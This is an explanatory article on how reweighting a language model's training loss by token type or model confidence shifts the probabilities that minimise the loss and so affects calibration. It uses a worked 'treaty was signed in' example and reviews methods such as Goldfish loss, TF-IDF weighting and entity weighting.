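# Does reweighting the training loss by token type or model confidence destroy a language model's calibration?

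## What are calibration and loss reweighting in a language model?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. For example, forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on seven out of ten of the days they cover. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also make forecasts, but about text. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted each piece of a text. Loss reweighting multiplies the loss by a larger factor for some pieces than for others.

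### Next-token prediction and log loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text before some position, called the context, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that a model with the right next-token probabilities in every context therefore has the right probabilities for whole texts.

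For example, the context "The treaty was signed in" might be followed in the training data by "Paris" 50% of the time, "Vienna" 20% of the time, and "an" (as in "an undisclosed location") 30% of the time. These frequencies are the true distribution, q. The probabilities the model gives to the same tokens are the predicted distribution, p. "Paris" and "Vienna", but not "an", are named entities, which are names of particular people, places or organisations.

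The network does not produce p directly. It computes a score s(x) for each token x, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(x) = exp(s(x)) / Σ exp(s(x′)), where the sum runs over all tokens x′.

Scores of 1.61, 0.69 and 1.10 for "Paris", "Vienna" and "an" have exponentials of about 5, 2 and 3. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Because the probabilities sum to 1, raising one token's score lowers every other token's probability.

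At each position in the training text, the token that actually comes next is the target token, and the probability the model gave it is the target confidence. The log loss (also called cross-entropy or negative log likelihood) is minus the natural logarithm of the target confidence. If the text continues with "Vienna" and the model gave "Vienna" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. At a target confidence of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. The loss on that token doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens.

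The formula contains no q. The true distribution enters only because the same context, or contexts like it, turn up many times with different continuations. Averaged over those continuations, the log loss is

−Σ q(x) log p(x) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

The first term on the right is the entropy of q, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and does not depend on p. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p. It is never negative, because log u ≤ u − 1 for any positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = p(x)/q(x) shows that the negative of the divergence, Σ q(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), is at most Σ p(x) − Σ q(x), which is at most zero. The average log loss is therefore lowest only when p = q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) give the same split into entropy and divergence in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

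In the treaty example, the entropy is 1.030 (in natural-log units), and a model with p = q has that same average loss. A model that instead predicts 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 has an average loss of 1.122. The difference of 0.092 is the KL divergence. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode the data with a code built for the wrong distribution. In this example, that number is about 0.13 bits per token.

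A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when p equals q, and strictly proper if no other p reaches that minimum. Statisticians usually speak of scoring rules rather than losses, and some flip the sign and maximise the score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) follows this convention and explains that strict propriety is appealing because it gives a forecaster no reason to state anything but her real belief.

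Many reasonable-looking losses fail this test. An example is one minus the target confidence, which also falls as the model gives the target more probability. In the treaty example, a model with p = q has an expected loss of 0.62. A model that puts all its probability on "Paris" has the lowest possible expected loss, 0.50, even though "Paris" is wrong half of the time.

### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

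Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Accuracy depends only on which token the model ranks first. After "The treaty was signed in", the model with p = q, the model with 0.7 on "Paris" and a model with 0.99 on "Paris" all rank "Paris" first. All three are therefore right half of the time, but only the model with p = q is calibrated.

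Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distribution is. The 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 model is sharper than the true distribution, with an entropy of 0.80 against 1.03, and calculating this requires no data. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) treats sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone and calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. It recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

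A forecaster can follow the second half of that advice, calibration, without the first. One who always announces the long-run average for the date, regardless of current conditions, is calibrated by construction but not very useful. A language model could do the same by ignoring the context and giving every token its overall frequency in the training text. So p = q in every context is sufficient for calibration but not necessary. Minimizing the log loss does require p = q, because a model that ignores context incurs a KL penalty in nearly every sentence.

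All this applies at the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier whose error rate on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% late in training, while its loss on the same images rose because its predicted probabilities got worse. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) states more generally that networks trained on proper losses are often uncalibrated. That claim is somewhat out of date even for image models. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer architectures were both accurate and well calibrated.

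*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites strong theoretical and empirical evidence that base models, which have only been pretrained on log loss, are typically calibrated on the next token. This is partly because calibration requires much less than a perfect model. If a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence in just those cases would reduce the loss, and the change is simple enough that the model should learn it in training.

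Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take all the responses whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a common factor, and renormalise. At a factor of 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to that factor is equal in size to the gap between the total probability the model gives those responses and their actual share of the data. So if there is a gap, the model is not yet at a minimum of the loss. Kalai and colleagues note that this gap is a weak measure of calibration, since it is also zero for a uniform distribution over all responses. The argument also depends on using the plain log loss, because the slope of a different loss would be zero somewhere else.

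### Calibrated to what?

The frequencies in q are frequencies in text. If half of the documents give "Paris", a calibrated model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.5, regardless of where the diplomats met. A model calibrated to its training text is therefore calibrated to correctness only to the extent that the text is accurate and resembles the questions people later ask. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that calibration is always defined relative to a particular data distribution, so a model can be calibrated on one collection of questions and not on another.

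Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model can make many false statements. Base models may copy factual errors from their training text. Even if that text is flawless, a calibrated model will make some errors, because facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, cannot be inferred from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model's probabilities can still help identify which statements to doubt.

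The two notions are closest for multiple-choice questions, where a single token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on such questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains on rewards instead of log loss. A free-form answer can be worded in many ways, so token probabilities don't translate directly into confidence in the answer.

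### Measuring calibration

Researchers can't observe q directly, so they group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. "Confidence" here means the probability the model assigns to the token it ranks as most likely. Target confidence is the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next, so the two differ whenever the top-ranked token is wrong.

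Imagine 200 predictions, sorted into bins of width 0.2, with the two lowest bins empty:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 50 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Here the first point lies slightly above it (underconfidence) and the other two lie below it (overconfidence). The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the absolute gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions, which gives 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125. Comparing overall confidence (0.80) with overall accuracy (0.70) would give 0.10, because the underconfident bin would cancel some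 of the overconfidence.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured an average ECE of 0.163 over seven benchmark tasks for Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. After they fine-tuned it with plain log loss on training data for the same tasks, its average ECE was 0.034. They used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, whereas Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, and the choice of bins can change the measured ECE.

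ECE in this form also misses errors in the probabilities of tokens other than the model's first choice. In the treaty context, a model that predicts "Paris" 0.5, "Vienna" 0.5 and "an" 0 passes the test if the tie is broken towards "Paris", because "Paris" has the right probability. But its probabilities for the other two tokens are badly wrong.

### Weighting the loss

Write pₜ for the target confidence at position t of a training text. The weighted log loss is

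L = −Σₜ wₜ log pₜ,

and with every weight wₜ equal to 1 it is the ordinary log loss. A weight of 0 removes a token's prediction from the loss, though the token stays in the context for later ones.

When the weight comes from the model itself, training can make the target token less likely. Training software computes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters (the gradient) and adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss. If the weight is the target confidence p, the loss on one token is −p ln p, and by default the software differentiates both factors. The slope with respect to p is then −(ln p + 1). At p = 0.2 the slope is +0.61, so reducing the loss means lowering p. The same happens at any target confidence below about 0.37.

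Stop-gradient prevents this by treating the weight as a constant while the software computes the update. The slope becomes −p × (1/p) = −1, and every step raises the target's probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses stop-gradient, written sg(·), in Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which weights each token's log loss by its target confidence. Training then no longer follows the slope of the printed loss, so finding the optimum means finding where the updates from different target tokens balance.

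Weights can depend on the context, the identity of the target token, the target confidence, and the whole predicted distribution. The table shows the weights each might produce in the treaty example for a model that currently has p = q.

| Signal | Example of a weight | "Paris" | "Vienna" | "an" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 1.5 for text from a trusted source | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Identity of the target token | 2 for named entities, 1 otherwise | 2 | 2 | 1 |
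| Target confidence | DFT: p | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Target confidence | focal loss with γ = 1: 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Whole predicted distribution | entropy of p | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Focal loss, which comes from computer vision, has the opposite effect to DFT because it shrinks the loss on tokens the model already predicts well. Some methods combine signals. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) uses both target probability and entropy, and the "calibration" in its title means adjusting those training signals, not matching probabilities to frequencies. *VCORE* (2025), a method for training on worked reasoning, lists confidence, importance and estimated influence on whether the final answer is correct among the signals used in earlier work.

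Some people reweight the loss because some target tokens are noise that a model should not copy, and because rare facts count for little in an unweighted average over billions of tokens. Others want to save computation by focusing training on the tokens the model can still learn the most from.

Plain log loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.2 to "Vienna" and 0.3 to "an". Weighting the loss may shift this optimum. If it does, we also need to know which tokens gain probability, how much they gain, and whether a later correction can recover the original probabilities.

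## When does a weighted loss still reward the true probabilities?

Giving a token's log loss a weight of 2 has the same effect as including that occurrence in the training data twice, and a weight of 0 deletes it. Unweighted log loss is lowest when the model predicts the frequencies in the data, so weighted log loss is lowest when it predicts the frequencies after counting each occurrence as many times as its weight. The true probabilities remain optimal only if the weighting leaves the proportions of next tokens unchanged.

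### The test

The argument covers any weight that does not depend on the model being trained. Such a weight can depend on the context, the next token, the text after it, the document's source or a random draw. Weights computed from the model's current confidence need separate treatment.

Take one context and every place where it occurs. Let w̄(x) be the average weight at the places where token x comes next. The average loss in this context is

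−Σ q(x) w̄(x) log p(x).

The products q(x) w̄(x) add up to W, the average weight in the context. If W is positive, dividing by it gives a probability distribution, r(x) = q(x) w̄(x) / W, and the loss becomes

W × (−Σ r(x) log p(x)).

This is a constant times the plain log loss, with r in place of q, so it is lowest only when p = r. The optimum is therefore

p(x) = q(x) × w̄(x) / W.

If a token's average weight is above the average for the context, its probability rises by a factor equal to the ratio of the two. The optimum equals q exactly when w̄(x) is the same for every token that can come next. If it differs between tokens in any context, the loss is improper.

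The test can catch weights that look harmless. A weight of 1.5 for text from a trusted source treats all next tokens alike if the context reveals the source. But suppose "The treaty was signed in" occurs 100 times, nothing in the context identifies the source, and the trusted documents more often give "Vienna":

| | "Paris" | "Vienna" | "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in trusted documents | 10 | 18 | 12 |
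| Occurrences in other documents | 40 | 2 | 18 |
| True probability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average weight | 1.10 | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Optimum | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The average weight in this context is 1.20, so the probability of "Vienna" rises, that of "Paris" falls and that of "an" stays the same. The model is now calibrated to a corpus with 1.5 times as many trusted documents. A developer may well prefer that corpus, but the model is no longer calibrated to the original one.

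### Weights that depend on the next token

Weights tied to the identity of the next token, such as extra weight for named entities, generally fail the test. A recent example comes from Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*. TF-IDF is a measure of how distinctive a word is for a document. They multiply the number of times a token appears in its own sequence by a factor that shrinks as more of the recent sequences contain it:

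ln((1 + N) / (1 + n)) + 1,

where N is the number of recent sequences and n is how many of them contain the token. With N = 128, suppose "Paris" appears in 2 sequences, "Vienna" in 1 and "an" in 63, and each appears once in its own sequence. The weights are then about 4.8, 5.2 and 1.7 before a rescaling that sets their average over the batch to 1. The optimum is 0.61 for "Paris", 0.26 for "Vienna" and 0.13 for "an", which loses more than half of its true probability.

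Li and colleagues wanted to reduce verbatim memorisation, and the longest memorised strings became 14% shorter on average across five models. They found that the weighting preserved perplexity, which is the exponential of the average unweighted log loss. At the optimum just calculated, perplexity in the treaty context would be about 10% higher than with the true probabilities. Their models probably stayed well short of the weighted optimum, because they started from pretrained checkpoints and the memorisation and perplexity runs made only one pass over the data. Li and colleagues evaluated memorisation, perplexity, summarisation and question answering, but not calibration.

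A more extreme case is a weight of zero for one token. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes pretraining that ignores the loss on the token marking the end of a document. In any context where the text could also continue, the loss is lowest when this token has a probability of zero. If documents end there 20% of the time, every other token's probability is then too high by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, but these tokens keep the right proportions to one another.

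### Weights that depend only on the context

Context-only weights pass the test because w̄(x) = W for every x. The average loss is W times the sum of the entropy of q and the KL divergence from q to p. Multiplying the divergence by a positive constant changes its steepness without moving its minimum.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in an appendix to *Sharpen Without Search*, as an argument against a method they considered. They train a student model on its own answers and want it to favour complete answers to which a frozen teacher model assigns high probability. One option was to multiply the divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions at each position by a weight for the whole answer. But they point out that such weights only change which contexts contribute, not the distribution the student should match in each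 context. They therefore weight the log-likelihood of the answers instead, which does change the distribution the student learns.

The difference matters because an answer's weight can depend on text that comes after the current position. A divergence compares the two distributions over all possible next tokens, so a large weight favours none of them. Log loss scores only the token that came next. In the treaty example, if continuations starting with "Paris" get three times the weight of the others, the optimal probabilities under log loss are 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, whereas applying the same weights to a divergence from q leaves the optimum at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

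### When the model cannot fit every context

A proper loss guarantees that the optimal predictions are the true probabilities only if the model can represent them. For example, a model might be too small to distinguish two equally common contexts, so it has to make the same prediction in both. "Paris" comes next 80% of the time in the first context and 20% of the time in the second. Plain log loss is minimized by predicting 0.5 for "Paris". This is wrong in both contexts, but it is calibrated, because "Paris" comes next half of the time overall.

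If the first context instead gets a weight of 3, the best shared prediction becomes (3 × 0.8 + 0.2)/4 = 0.65. "Paris" still follows half of the time, so the model is overconfident in it by 15 percentage points. The prediction is closer to the truth in the first context but further from it in the second. So even a weight that depends only on the context can harm calibration if the model lacks the capacity to fit q everywhere.

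*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) explains that a low-capacity model must make some errors, and that weights typically change the fit by changing how much each error adds to the loss. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes a related effect in forecast evaluation, where a weighted and an unweighted score may rank two imperfect forecasts differently even if both scores are proper.

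It is less clear how much this matters for large networks. Statisticians have studied weights on inputs mainly as a remedy for covariate shift, where inputs occur with different frequencies in use than in training. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), the correction is unnecessary if the model can represent the true function, but even high-capacity models cannot always do so in practice.

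*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) offers a theoretical explanation for a different finding by Byrd and Lipton, that the effect of weights fades during training if a network can separate the training data, meaning that it can classify every example correctly. A language model might come close to this if we fine-tune it many times on the same few documents. But in a pretraining test of the Apertus recipe, a model with 3 billion parameters still had a training loss of 1.84 after 100 billion tokens, which corresponds to a typical target confidence of about 0.16. Much of that loss is the entropy of the text itself, which no model can remove, so we shouldn't expect separation to make the weights stop mattering in pretraining.

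If every possible next token in a context has weight zero, the loss there is zero whatever the model predicts. The loss is then proper in that context but not strictly proper, because the true probabilities minimize it and so does any other prediction. The model's predictions there depend on what it learned from similar contexts and in earlier training.

### Goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) deliberately created such gaps in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*. Their Goldfish loss leaves out roughly one token in k, so that a model never learns a whole passage word for word. A hash function turns the h tokens before each position into a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1, and training skips the loss at that position if the number is below 1/k. The published formula writes the mask as a function of the target token, but the method's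 description shows that it depends only on the h preceding tokens. The mask is therefore a context-only weight, always 0 or always 1 in a given context, so it passes the test.

The same h tokens always produce the same decision, so repeated copies of a passage have the same gaps. Hans and colleagues compared this with dropping each token at random. Random dropping also passes the test, since every token has the same average weight of 1 − 1/k, and it leaves no context permanently without a training signal. But it lets a model eventually learn a repeated passage in full. With fixed gaps and h = 7, a model might never learn that "Power" completes "the Los Angeles Department of Water and", so Hans and colleagues suggest h = 13, because sequences that long rarely recur.

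In their most demanding experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. With standard loss it memorised 84 of them verbatim, and with Goldfish loss at k = 4 it memorised none. In a more ordinary pretraining run with the same k, 81% of the model's attempts to reproduce repeated documents first went wrong at a token the loss had skipped, as we would expect if the model has to guess there.

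Those guesses seem reasonable on new text. Loss on unseen documents fell more slowly with Goldfish loss than with the standard loss, but ended up similar once Hans and colleagues matched the number of tokens that counted towards the loss. Most long contexts in new text did not occur in training, so a model has to generalise to them under either loss.

Earlier training can teach a model the tokens that Goldfish loss skips. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied Goldfish loss with k = 2 and h = 13 to the continued training of models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Memorisation was far lower than with standard loss, but it rose slightly in the larger model as training went on, probably because that model had already memorised the skipped tokens when it was pretrained on Wikipedia.

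Later pretraining runs skipped far fewer tokens. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), models of up to 8 billion parameters trained with 2% of tokens skipped did about as well on benchmarks as models trained with standard loss. Apertus uses the same rate and hashes a window of 50 tokens. Read literally, however, its pseudocode includes the target token as the last of those 50, so the weight depends on the outcome. If the hash excluded "Paris" after a particular stretch of text, the optimal probabilities there would be 0 for "Paris", 0.4 for "Vienna" and 0.6 for "an".

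In practice the distortion is probably small outside heavily repeated passages. A stretch of 49 tokens rarely recurs exactly, and the hash excludes different tokens after similar stretches. Averaged over many similar stretches, each possible next token has a weight of about 0.98, so a model that generalises across them learns nearly the right probabilities.

### Sentence-completion loss

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, skipped tokens for another reason. They argued that factual errors tend to come late in a sentence, when the earlier words leave few correct ways to continue. They therefore excluded every token before a cut-off from their sentence-completion loss. They tried three cut-offs: halfway through the sentence, a random point between 25% and 75% of its length, and its grammatical root, which is usually the main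 verb.

All three cut-offs depend on text the model has not yet seen. If we treat each word as one token, the word after "The treaty was signed in" is the sixth in its sentence. With the halfway cut-off, it counts towards the loss only if the sentence has at most 12 tokens. Suppose 90% of the sentences that continue with "Paris" or "Vienna" are that short, but only 60% of those that continue with "an". The average weights are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the probabilities that minimise the loss are 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. Training on this loss inflates the probabilities of words that lead to a quick ending, most of all the full stop, because the last token of a sentence always falls after the halfway point.

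The grammatical cut-off can rule out a word. In "The treaty was finally signed", the root is "signed", so "finally" comes too early to count toward the loss. After "The treaty was", the optimal model therefore gives "finally" a probability of zero, however often it appears there in the data. A cut-off based only on the preceding text, such as skipping the first five tokens of every sentence, would avoid this bias, but the model would still get no direct training on how sentences begin.

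The loss improved factual accuracy. Lee and colleagues continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, adding the article's title to each sentence. With a sampling method they designed to reduce factual errors, 27.6% of the named entities in its output did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Adding the halfway cut-off reduced this to 23.6% and doubled the share of continuations supported by Wikipedia from 8.7% to 17.4%, but repetition also rose, from 8.0% to 14.4%. They did not measure calibration, and neither factual accuracy nor repetition measures how far the model's probabilities moved from the true ones.

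## What happens when named entities get more or less weight?

A model trained to the optimum with extra loss weight on names mentions people, places and organisations more often than its training text does, and less often if names get reduced weight. Statisticians worked out the size of this shift while studying how to judge forecasts of rare and extreme events.

### The forecaster's dilemma

An earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people in 2009. In 2012 a court found six scientists and a government official guilty of involuntary manslaughter, in a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the trial as an example of judging forecasters only after a disaster. If people always do this, a forecaster does best by predicting disaster every time,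 and skilful forecasters look incompetent.

Looking only at disasters amounts to giving them a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that multiplying a proper score by any weight w(y) that varies with the outcome y makes it improper. If the true distribution is q, the forecast with the best expected score is

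p(y) = w(y) q(y) / Σ w(y′) q(y′), where the sum runs over all outcomes y′.

This optimum is the same for weighted log loss and every other weighted proper score, because a weight acts like extra copies of an outcome. Replacing log loss with another proper loss and keeping the weights would therefore not help. Gneiting and Ranjan also proposed a weighted score that stays proper, and *localizing strictly proper scoring rules* gives a procedure for constructing many more.

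Lerch and colleagues showed in a simulation how misleading the improper version can be. They drew 10,000 random numbers, each from a bell curve whose centre changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the centre and stated the right distribution. Another, "the extremist", added 2.5 to the centre every time. Over all cases, the average log loss was 1.22 for the right forecast and 5.90 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower loss, 1.88 against 2.30. This reversal disappeared when the centre almost completely determined the outcome, because the right forecast then predicted the extreme outcomes too.

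Comparing language models by their loss on named entities alone has the same flaw. In the treaty example, 5 out of every 7 names are "Paris" and 2 are "Vienna". On these tokens, a model with p = q has an average loss of 0.95. A model that assigns 0.71 to "Paris", 0.29 to "Vienna" and zero to "an" has a lower average loss, 0.60, even though "an" occurs 30% of the time.

### The treaty example with weighted names

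Suppose every entity token has a weight of 5 and every other token has a weight of 1. The products of weight and true probability are 2.5 for "Paris", 1.0 for "Vienna" and 0.3 for "an". Dividing by their sum, 3.8, gives optimal probabilities of 0.66, 0.26 and 0.08. A model that reaches this optimum is overconfident in "Paris" by 16 percentage points, and its perplexity in this context is 23% higher than with the true probabilities.

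"Paris" is still 2.5 times as likely as "Vienna", because both have the same weight, so comparing only the two cities' probabilities would not reveal a problem. But "an" loses almost three quarters of its probability. In other contexts, the words that lose probability would be "unknown", "unclear", "someone" and other wording that lets a writer avoid giving a name.

The odds of "an" against the two names fall by a factor of 5, from 3:7 to 3:35. The log-odds fall by ln 5, or 1.61, in every context. At the optimum, the weighting has the same effect as adding 1.61 to the score of every name before the softmax.

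The change in probability does depend on the context. If names have a total true probability of e, the optimum gives them 5e/(1 + 4e). This turns 1% into 5%, and 99% into 99.8%. The change is largest when e is 31%, which becomes 69%. So the distortion is small where the text almost always or almost never continues with a name, and large where a name and something else are both plausible. The simulated forecasts similarly showed problems only where outcomes were hard to predict.

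A large weight can also change which token the model ranks first. If names have a weight of 5 and the next token is "an" 60% of the time, "Paris" 30% and "Vienna" 10%, the probabilities that minimize the weighted loss are 0.23, 0.58 and 0.19. The model would then pick "Paris" and be right 30% of the time instead of 60%. At this weight, a name ranks above any non-name that is less than five times as common.

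The table shows the optimum in the original example for several weights on names, with the weight of "an" fixed at 1.

| Weight on names | "Paris" | "Vienna" | "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 1.1 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If names get a weight of 0, every "an" in the training data lowers their probability and nothing raises it. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a real model would only get closer to the optimum of zero the longer it trained. But in contexts where a name is the only possible continuation, the model gets no direct training, as at the positions that Goldfish loss skips.

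These shifts also compound over a text. In a passage with five independent points like the one in the treaty sentence, a model with the true probabilities produces something other than a name at least once 83% of the time. With a weight of 5 on names, this falls to 34%.

### Where in a name the distortion falls

Most names are longer than one token. Giving name tokens more or less weight distorts the model's probabilities only where the context doesn't determine whether the next token belongs to a name, as is usually true at a name's first token.

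Inside a name, the context often makes it clear that the next token is also part of the name. After "The treaty was signed in San", the next token might be "Francisco" 70% of the time and "Salvador" 30% of the time. Both are parts of names, so both have a weight of 5, and the optimal predictions are still 0.7 and 0.3. With a weight of 0, the model would get no training at this position.

The distortion returns where the name could end. Suppose "City" follows "The treaty was signed in New York" 20% of the time, and the other continuations, such as a comma or "in", are not part of the name. With a weight of 5, the optimal probability of "City" is (5 × 0.2)/(5 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 56%. The model would write longer names, on average, than those in its training text. With a weight of 0, it would stop at "New York" every time.

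The ratio between two names' probabilities stays the same only if their first tokens have the same weight. These weights can differ if developers assign them to vocabulary entries, because a tokenizer splits many rare names into fragments that also begin ordinary words. If "Vienna" started with such a fragment, with a weight of 1, and "Paris" had a weight of 5, the optimal probabilities would be 0.83 for "Paris", 0.10 for "an" and 0.07 for the fragment, so "Vienna" would lose two thirds of its probability.

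### Extra weight on informative words

Sadeq, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Improvement of Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, gave each vocabulary entry its own weight between 1 and 5. They based the weights on how much more often than chance a word occurs near the other words in its documents, which tends to favour names. Their models were similar to BERT, an older kind of model that fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides. The weights depend on which word fills the gap, so the loss is improper.

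They also hid informative words more often, at rates ranging from 15% for the least informative to 50% for the most. This acts as a second weight. If training hides "Paris" 50% of the times it occurs and "an" only 15%, then "Paris" is the answer 3.3 times too often relative to "an". For the most and least informative words, the two effects combine into a factor of 16.7. If both cities in the treaty example were rated most informative and "an" least informative, the optimal probability of "an" would be about 0.025.

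The examples in Sadeq and colleagues' paper show a shift in this direction. In one, the model had to name the organisation that runs a satellite that measured dust landing on the Amazon. A model trained with uniform weights and masking ranked "unknown" first, at 11%, followed by "the" and "unclear". The reweighted model's top three were "nasa", at 6%, "brazil" and "amazon". NASA is correct, so the shift helped here, but the formula predicts the same shift where "unknown" is the right word.

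In eight of the ten printed examples, the reweighted model gave its first choice a lower probability than the uniform model gave its own, often because several specific words had replaced one common one. The examples therefore don't support the conclusion that the reweighted model was more confident overall. We also can't tell from them whether calibration improved, because the reweighted model's first choice was correct in all ten.

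Sadeq and colleagues reported accuracy and ranking scores but did not measure calibration. On T-REx, a test of factual recall, the average of one over the correct answer's rank rose from 0.578 to 0.625. The penalty weights without the extra masking raised it only to 0.592. Part of the gain may not reflect new knowledge, because moving probability from generic words to specific ones improves the rank of any specific answer. The score on a grammar benchmark fell from 31.1 to 28.9, and Sadeq and colleagues suggest that giving less weight to very common words may hurt where syntax matters.

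Vocabulary weights are still in use. *POTracker* (2026), which describes a language model for writing power outage reports, includes them in a loss for ordinary left-to-right prediction. An optional step rescales the weights in each batch to average 1, which keeps the loss close in size to plain log loss. But this step multiplies every weight in the batch by the same number, so in a large batch it barely changes the optimum of the weighted loss.

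Hu, He and colleagues (2024) used a much weaker version in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to recall a relevant fact before answering a question. In those facts, they gave a weight of 1.1 to tokens inside named entities and to 30 other tokens that they identified as important from the model's attention pattern.

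They found the names by running a tagger over the whole fact, so a token's weight can depend on the text after it. For example, "The" might have a weight of 1.1 in "The Hague" and 1 in "The city". In a given context, the average weight of "The" is between these values. The loss is improper, but a weight of 1.1 can't move the total probability of names by more than 2.4 percentage points in any context.

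In one version, Hu and colleagues inserted the type of each entity before its name. If a place label comes between "signed in" and "Paris", the label already indicates that a name follows. The alternatives to "Paris" are then only other names, such as "Vienna", so the weight no longer distorts the prediction of the name's first token. The choice between naming a place and avoiding a name is now made at the label, and that choice stays undistorted only if the label's weight is 1.

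Hu and colleagues measured a small benefit when they added the entity weights to TruthX, a method that edits a model's internal representations. Three scores on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points. The researchers used a single random seed, so chance could explain a difference of this size. Their other benchmark, FACTOR, tests whether a model gives the true completion of a passage a higher likelihood than false ones, and neither benchmark measures calibration.

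### Less weight on doubtful facts

Some developers want the opposite, because fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know can teach it to make things up. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, fine-tuned models on chatbot answers in which an automated pipeline had marked the spans that state facts. Each sentence also had a risk score from 0 to 1, higher when its claims had less support.

The knowledge mask, a simple baseline, drops every factual span from the loss unless its support is perfect. In the treaty example, suppose the mask drops half of the occurrences of each city. Each city then has an average weight of 0.5, and the optimal probabilities are 0.38 for "Paris", 0.15 for "Vienna" and 0.46 for "an". The model becomes underconfident in both cities and more likely to avoid naming one. A developer might want that, but the probabilities no longer match the training text.

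PRISM itself keeps the ordinary loss on every token and adds a penalty for some factual ones, equal to

−c ln(1 − target confidence).

The factor c grows with the sentence's risk score. The penalty lowers the target token's probability and keeps the other tokens in the same proportions to each other. It applies only if the target token would still rank first after its probability is multiplied by 1 minus the risk.

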